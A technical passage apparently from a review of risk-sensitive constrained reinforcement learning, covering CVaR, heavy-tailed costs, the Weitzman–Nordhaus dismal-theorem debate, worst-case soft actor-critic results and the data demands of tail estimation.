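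Tail measures of the total cost don't detect streaks, since both paths have about the same total. Tail measures of single-step costs don't detect them either. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which minimises CVaR over the costs of individual steps, acknowledges that its measure treats isolated and clustered high-cost periods alike. The designer can account for streaks by assigning a cost of $k$ to the $k$th unsafe step in a row. A streak of 8 then has a total cost of 36, whereas streaks of 3, 3 and 2 have a combined cost of 15. The expected sum remains a suitable measure, as long as the state includes the length of the current streak.

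### The objection from a single run

A company that makes a million runs under the fire policy can expect about 100 fires and will usually have between 80 and 120, so its average cost will be close to 0.1 per run. Someone who makes 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of no fire and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 or more, so they can never lose exactly the expected total of 100. A person who makes a single run loses either nothing or 1,000, and if the loss is a death or a bankruptcy, no later run can make up for it. Critics of averaging therefore argue that expected cost is of little use to this person, because it averages over runs they will never make.

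Defenders of expected utility reply that averaging is justified even for a single choice, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives it from continuity and independence, without assuming repetition. They conclude that the severity of an irreversible loss belongs in the size of its cost, which one can find by asking the person to compare gambles. If a certain scrape seems exactly as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire, then a fire costs 1,000 scrapes. If the fire policy still seems worse than the scraping policy, then the person puts the cost of a fire above 1,000 scrapes, so the estimate was too low, which is not a reason to reject averaging.

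An expected cost can combine deaths and money if people can compare the two. Economists infer a price for deaths from choices about small risks. People who want €500 to accept an extra 1-in-20,000 chance of dying put the price of a death at €10 million. The same people might refuse any sum to accept a 50% chance. That doesn't contradict expected utility, because money may be of little use to them if they die. But a price that fits small risks may not fit large ones.

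For some losses there are no comparable choices to learn from. A designer might be able to say only that destroying an ecosystem is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as some minor harm. If the same range applied to the fire, the fire policy's expected cost would lie between 0.01 and 1, and the designer could not tell whether it was better than the scraping policy. With a separate limit on the probability of fire, the designer does not have to choose a weight for fire in advance. The limit still implies a weight, because the best multiplier for it is the amount of reward the designer gives up for each unit of risk avoided.

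Aversion to risk over the whole run raises a different difficulty. If $C$ scrapes in one run do $C^2$ harm, the expected-utility reply still holds, but the designer has to assign a cost of $C^2$ to the run as a whole, so the state must include the cost so far.

Someone who minimises CVaR for its own sake rejects the reply, because CVaR violates independence. They must then accept plans that they will want to abandon partway through, as in the coin example. Most people would probably find that harder to defend than assigning a high cost to a fire. The reply therefore answers the claim that an average is meaningless for a single run, but only when the costs reflect how bad each outcome is. Benchmarks usually assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, which is not meant to reflect severity.

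### Heavy tails

When the cost includes severity, its expected value can be infinite. Suppose the probability that a run costs more than $x$ is $x^{-a}$ for every $x$ above 1, which is a Pareto distribution. The mean is $a/(a-1)$ if $a$ is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Policies with infinite expected cost cannot meet any finite limit on it, and expected cost cannot rank them. Their CVaR is also infinite, because CVaR is never lower than the mean. VaR and the probability of exceeding a given cost remain finite.

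A finite mean can be almost impossible to estimate. If $a=1.1$, the mean is 11. One run in 1,000 costs more than 533, and the other 999 contribute only 5.1 of the 11, so an average over 1,000 runs will usually be well below the mean. The variance is infinite, so the standard error formula does not apply. Halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many runs, instead of four times as many. CVaR is also very sensitive to the shape of such a tail. It is 11 times VaR if $a=1.1$ and 6 times VaR if $a=1.2$, and 200 extreme observations could easily fail to reveal the difference.

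Real losses have an upper limit, so their mean is finite, but that limit can determine how large the mean is. With $a=0.5$, the expected cost is about 2,000 if a run's cost cannot exceed 1 million, and about 20,000 if it cannot exceed 100 million.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this kind of reasoning to climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Let $Y$ be the growth in the logarithm of consumption up to some future date. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, in proportion to $e^{-\eta Y}$ for some positive $\eta$. Its expected value is therefore proportional to

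$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta Y}\big].$$

The expectation of $e^{-\eta Y}$ is finite if $Y$ has a normal distribution with a known variance. But people have to estimate the variance from limited data, and Bayesian updating then gives $Y$ a Student's t distribution. As $Y$ becomes more negative, its probability density now falls only as a power of $|Y|$, while $e^{-\eta Y}$ grows exponentially, so the expectation is infinite. Taken literally, this result puts no limit on what society should give up now to secure a little consumption in that future. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. He accepted that a floor under consumption would make the answer finite, but the answer would then depend heavily on where the floor was.

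William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected that the second assumption implies people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how they behave. He agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters a lot. His reply makes it reasonable to expect a finite mean, but an analyst still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, and with a heavy tail that decision can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

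### Failure probability, CVaR and worst case as limits

A designer can also limit the tail directly. Let $\ell$ be the highest acceptable cost of a run and $\varepsilon$ a small probability.

| Limit | Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | $\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$ | How far a run exceeds $\ell$ |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le\ell$ | Differences within the worst share |
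| Worst case | $C\le\ell$ in every possible run | How likely the worst run is |

The limit on failure probability is equivalent to a limit of $\ell$ on VaR at level $\varepsilon$. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the failure-probability limit, and a policy that meets the worst-case limit meets both of the others. With $\ell=5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the scraping policy meets all three limits. The fire policy meets only the failure-probability limit, because fires are rare enough and that limit does not depend on their size. A worst-case limit would exclude even a policy with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fire, and for many physical tasks no policy could meet it.

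Stricter limits reduce the achievable reward. In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Zhaoxing Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) calculated the best reward for a small ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15. It was 15.00 when the limit applied to the mean, 12.07 when it applied to the worst half of runs and 9.40 when it applied to the worst tenth. These policies chose actions from the state alone. When the choice could also depend on how the cost so far compared with the costs the policy might have had, the figures were 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93. About four fifths of the loss at the 10% level therefore came from the policy's lack of memory. With this information, a policy can take more risk when its cost so far is low and stop when it has nearly reached the limit.

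Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, control the failure probability through the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and a mean below $\ell$:

$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Canary keeps the right-hand side at or below $\varepsilon$. It estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from every run in a batch, whereas a direct estimate counts only the few failures. Tangri and Calliess report that only Canary reliably met the limit on failure probability in all three simulated tasks. The method is very conservative, though. With $\ell=25$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a mean of 10, the standard deviation must not exceed 1.5, whereas 6.4 would be low enough if the costs were normally distributed. The method's stability also depends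 on costs being common, because if a batch contains no fire, the estimated variance leaves out the fire too.

### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Yang's dissertation develops one of the best-known algorithms for a CVaR limit, worst-case soft actor-critic, which he and his colleagues first published in 2021. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old transitions and encourages varied actions. An ordinary cost critic estimates only the mean of the future cost. Yang's critic also estimates the variance, and treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives

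$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx Q_C(s,a)+\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_C$ and $V_C$ are the estimated mean and variance, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At the 10% level, the formula adds 1.75 standard deviations to the mean. The algorithm uses this estimate instead of the mean cost to adjust its multiplier.

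Yang tested the algorithm on the task with one hazard and a limit of 15, training each version three times.

| Limit applied to | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR at 90% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

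Each CVaR version met its own limit, but only the strictest kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it also had the lowest reward. With a limit on the mean, the cost of the worst tenth was two and a half times as high as with no limit. One bad training run out of three could explain this. It could also explain why the version with CVaR at 90%, which is almost the mean, did better than the mean-limited version on both cost and reward.

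The normal approximation can overestimate or underestimate CVaR. For the fire policy it gives a CVaR of 27 at the 1% level, where the true value is 10, and 40 at the 0.01% level, where the true value is 1,000. Yang therefore built a second version in which a network estimates the quantiles of the future cost, and CVaR is the average of the highest ones. He compared the two versions on a toy problem about spies who retire early if they gather too little information, which gives the distribution of total cost two separate peaks. When CVaR was limited at the 10% level, only the normal version exceeded the limit.

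Yang then applied a limit to the worst half of runs in three navigation tasks, with ten repetitions each. The table gives the average cost of the worst half, with mean reward in brackets.

| Task and limit | Normal approximation | Quantile critic |
|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | 7.30 (0.66) | 7.18 (0.40) |
| PointGoal, 25 | 38.29 (19.50) | 22.60 (9.23) |
| CarButton, 25 | 62.97 (7.06) | 20.13 (0.64) |

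The quantile critic met the limit every time, but in CarButton it did so mainly by accomplishing very little, with a reward only 3% of an unconstrained policy's. Modelling the tail explains only part of the better results. When Yang limited just the mean, for which the shape of the distribution should not matter, the average cost in PointGoal was 40.4 with the normal critic and 23.4 with the quantile critic. He suggests that quantile estimation also improves exploration and reduces overfitting.

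The algorithm's definition of safety requires the CVaR limit to hold in every state the policy visits. In practice the multiplier responds to an average over stored states, so low risk in most of them can offset high risk in a few.

### When a tail limit is achievable

Tetteh and Fleming asked whether such methods can bring the tail within the limit without giving up the task. They applied four kinds of constraint to navigation among many hazards:

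- a critic that predicts whether a violation is avoidable;
- a record of the remaining budget in the state, with a penalty for overspending;
- a multiplier that responds to the worst recent runs;
- a quantile cost critic like Yang's.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint got stricter, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130, against a limit of 25. In the harder task PointButton1, where two kinds of constraint were repeated, that average stayed between 200 and 420.

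The result was the opposite for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial tails, several methods brought the worst tenth of runs within the limit and kept a high reward. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method with a stricter limit on the mean, so these tasks did not require a tail measure during training. Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail limit is achievable when the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can do this by slowing down. Among dense hazards, safe runs either earned little reward or were too rare. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a pattern in their results, not a demonstrated cause, and some of the results rest on a single training run.

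Caution can also stop a learner from finding good, safe policies. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2025) keeps a CVaR limit but collects data with a separate policy. This policy favours actions whose reward may be high and whose cost may be low, given the disagreement among several critics. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to model the largest costs and replays them more often. It reports far fewer violations during training than the methods it was compared with, at competitive rewards.

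Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, minimise a measure that uses every run but gives more weight to costly ones. The expectile at level $\nu$ is the number $\xi$ for which

$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\xi)_+\big]=(1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi-C)_+\big].$$

At $\nu=0.5$, the expectile $\xi$ is the mean. At $\nu=0.9$, costs above $\xi$ get nine times the weight of costs below it. The expectile is 0.50 for the scraping policy and 0.90 for the fire policy, so the fire policy ranks as worse. For costs that are never negative, however, this expectile cannot exceed nine times the mean. A loss of a million in one run in ten million also has a mean of 0.1, and its expectile is again 0.90.

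Patel and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, where the cost was the negative of the reward. At $\nu=0.9$ it had the lowest expectile in all three, the measure it was trained to minimise. On a pole-balancing task, its reward was $999.6\pm11.3$, compared with $965.0\pm147.9$ for a CVaR method. On a hopping task, its reward was about three times as high as the CVaR method's, but its standard deviation was 656, compared with 167. That looks more like better learning than greater caution. The experiments provide little evidence about safety limits, because the method has no separate cost and no limit.

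### How much more data CVaR needs

A plain estimate of CVaR at the 1% level from 1,000 runs averages only the ten with the highest cost. If the total cost is normally distributed, estimating CVaR to the same absolute precision as the mean takes about 4 times as many runs at the 10% level and 21 times as many at the 1% level. Training uses even smaller samples. One of Tetteh and Fleming's multipliers tracked the worst tenth of the last ten runs, which is a single run.

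Theoretical bounds also grow quickly as the tail share shrinks. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study a learner that can sample any transition from a simulator and applies CVaR again at every step. They prove that their algorithm needs at most a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\tau^2\epsilon^2},$$

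up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\tau$ is the tail share and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies this by 100. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) obtains the same dependence on $\tau$ from a more general analysis, with a less favourable dependence on $\gamma$. CVaR of a whole run is a different measure, so these results are only a rough guide to its data needs.

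Smoothing the observed costs can make better use of a small sample. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) replace each observed cost with a narrow bell curve, add the curves together and calculate CVaR from the result. With data from a heavy-tailed distribution, the error in CVaR shrank as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000. They caution that more samples may not much improve the estimate of the distribution itself. Smoothing also places almost no probability far above the largest observed cost.

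For the fire policy, estimating CVaR at 1% takes no more data than estimating the mean. All the policy's cost falls within the worst 1% of runs, so CVaR is exactly 100 times the mean and has the same relative error. That error is large because most samples of 1,000 runs contain no fire, and without one the estimates of the mean, the variance and CVaR are all zero. A tail measure gives a fire more weight once it appears in the data, but someone still has to observe a fire or simulate one.
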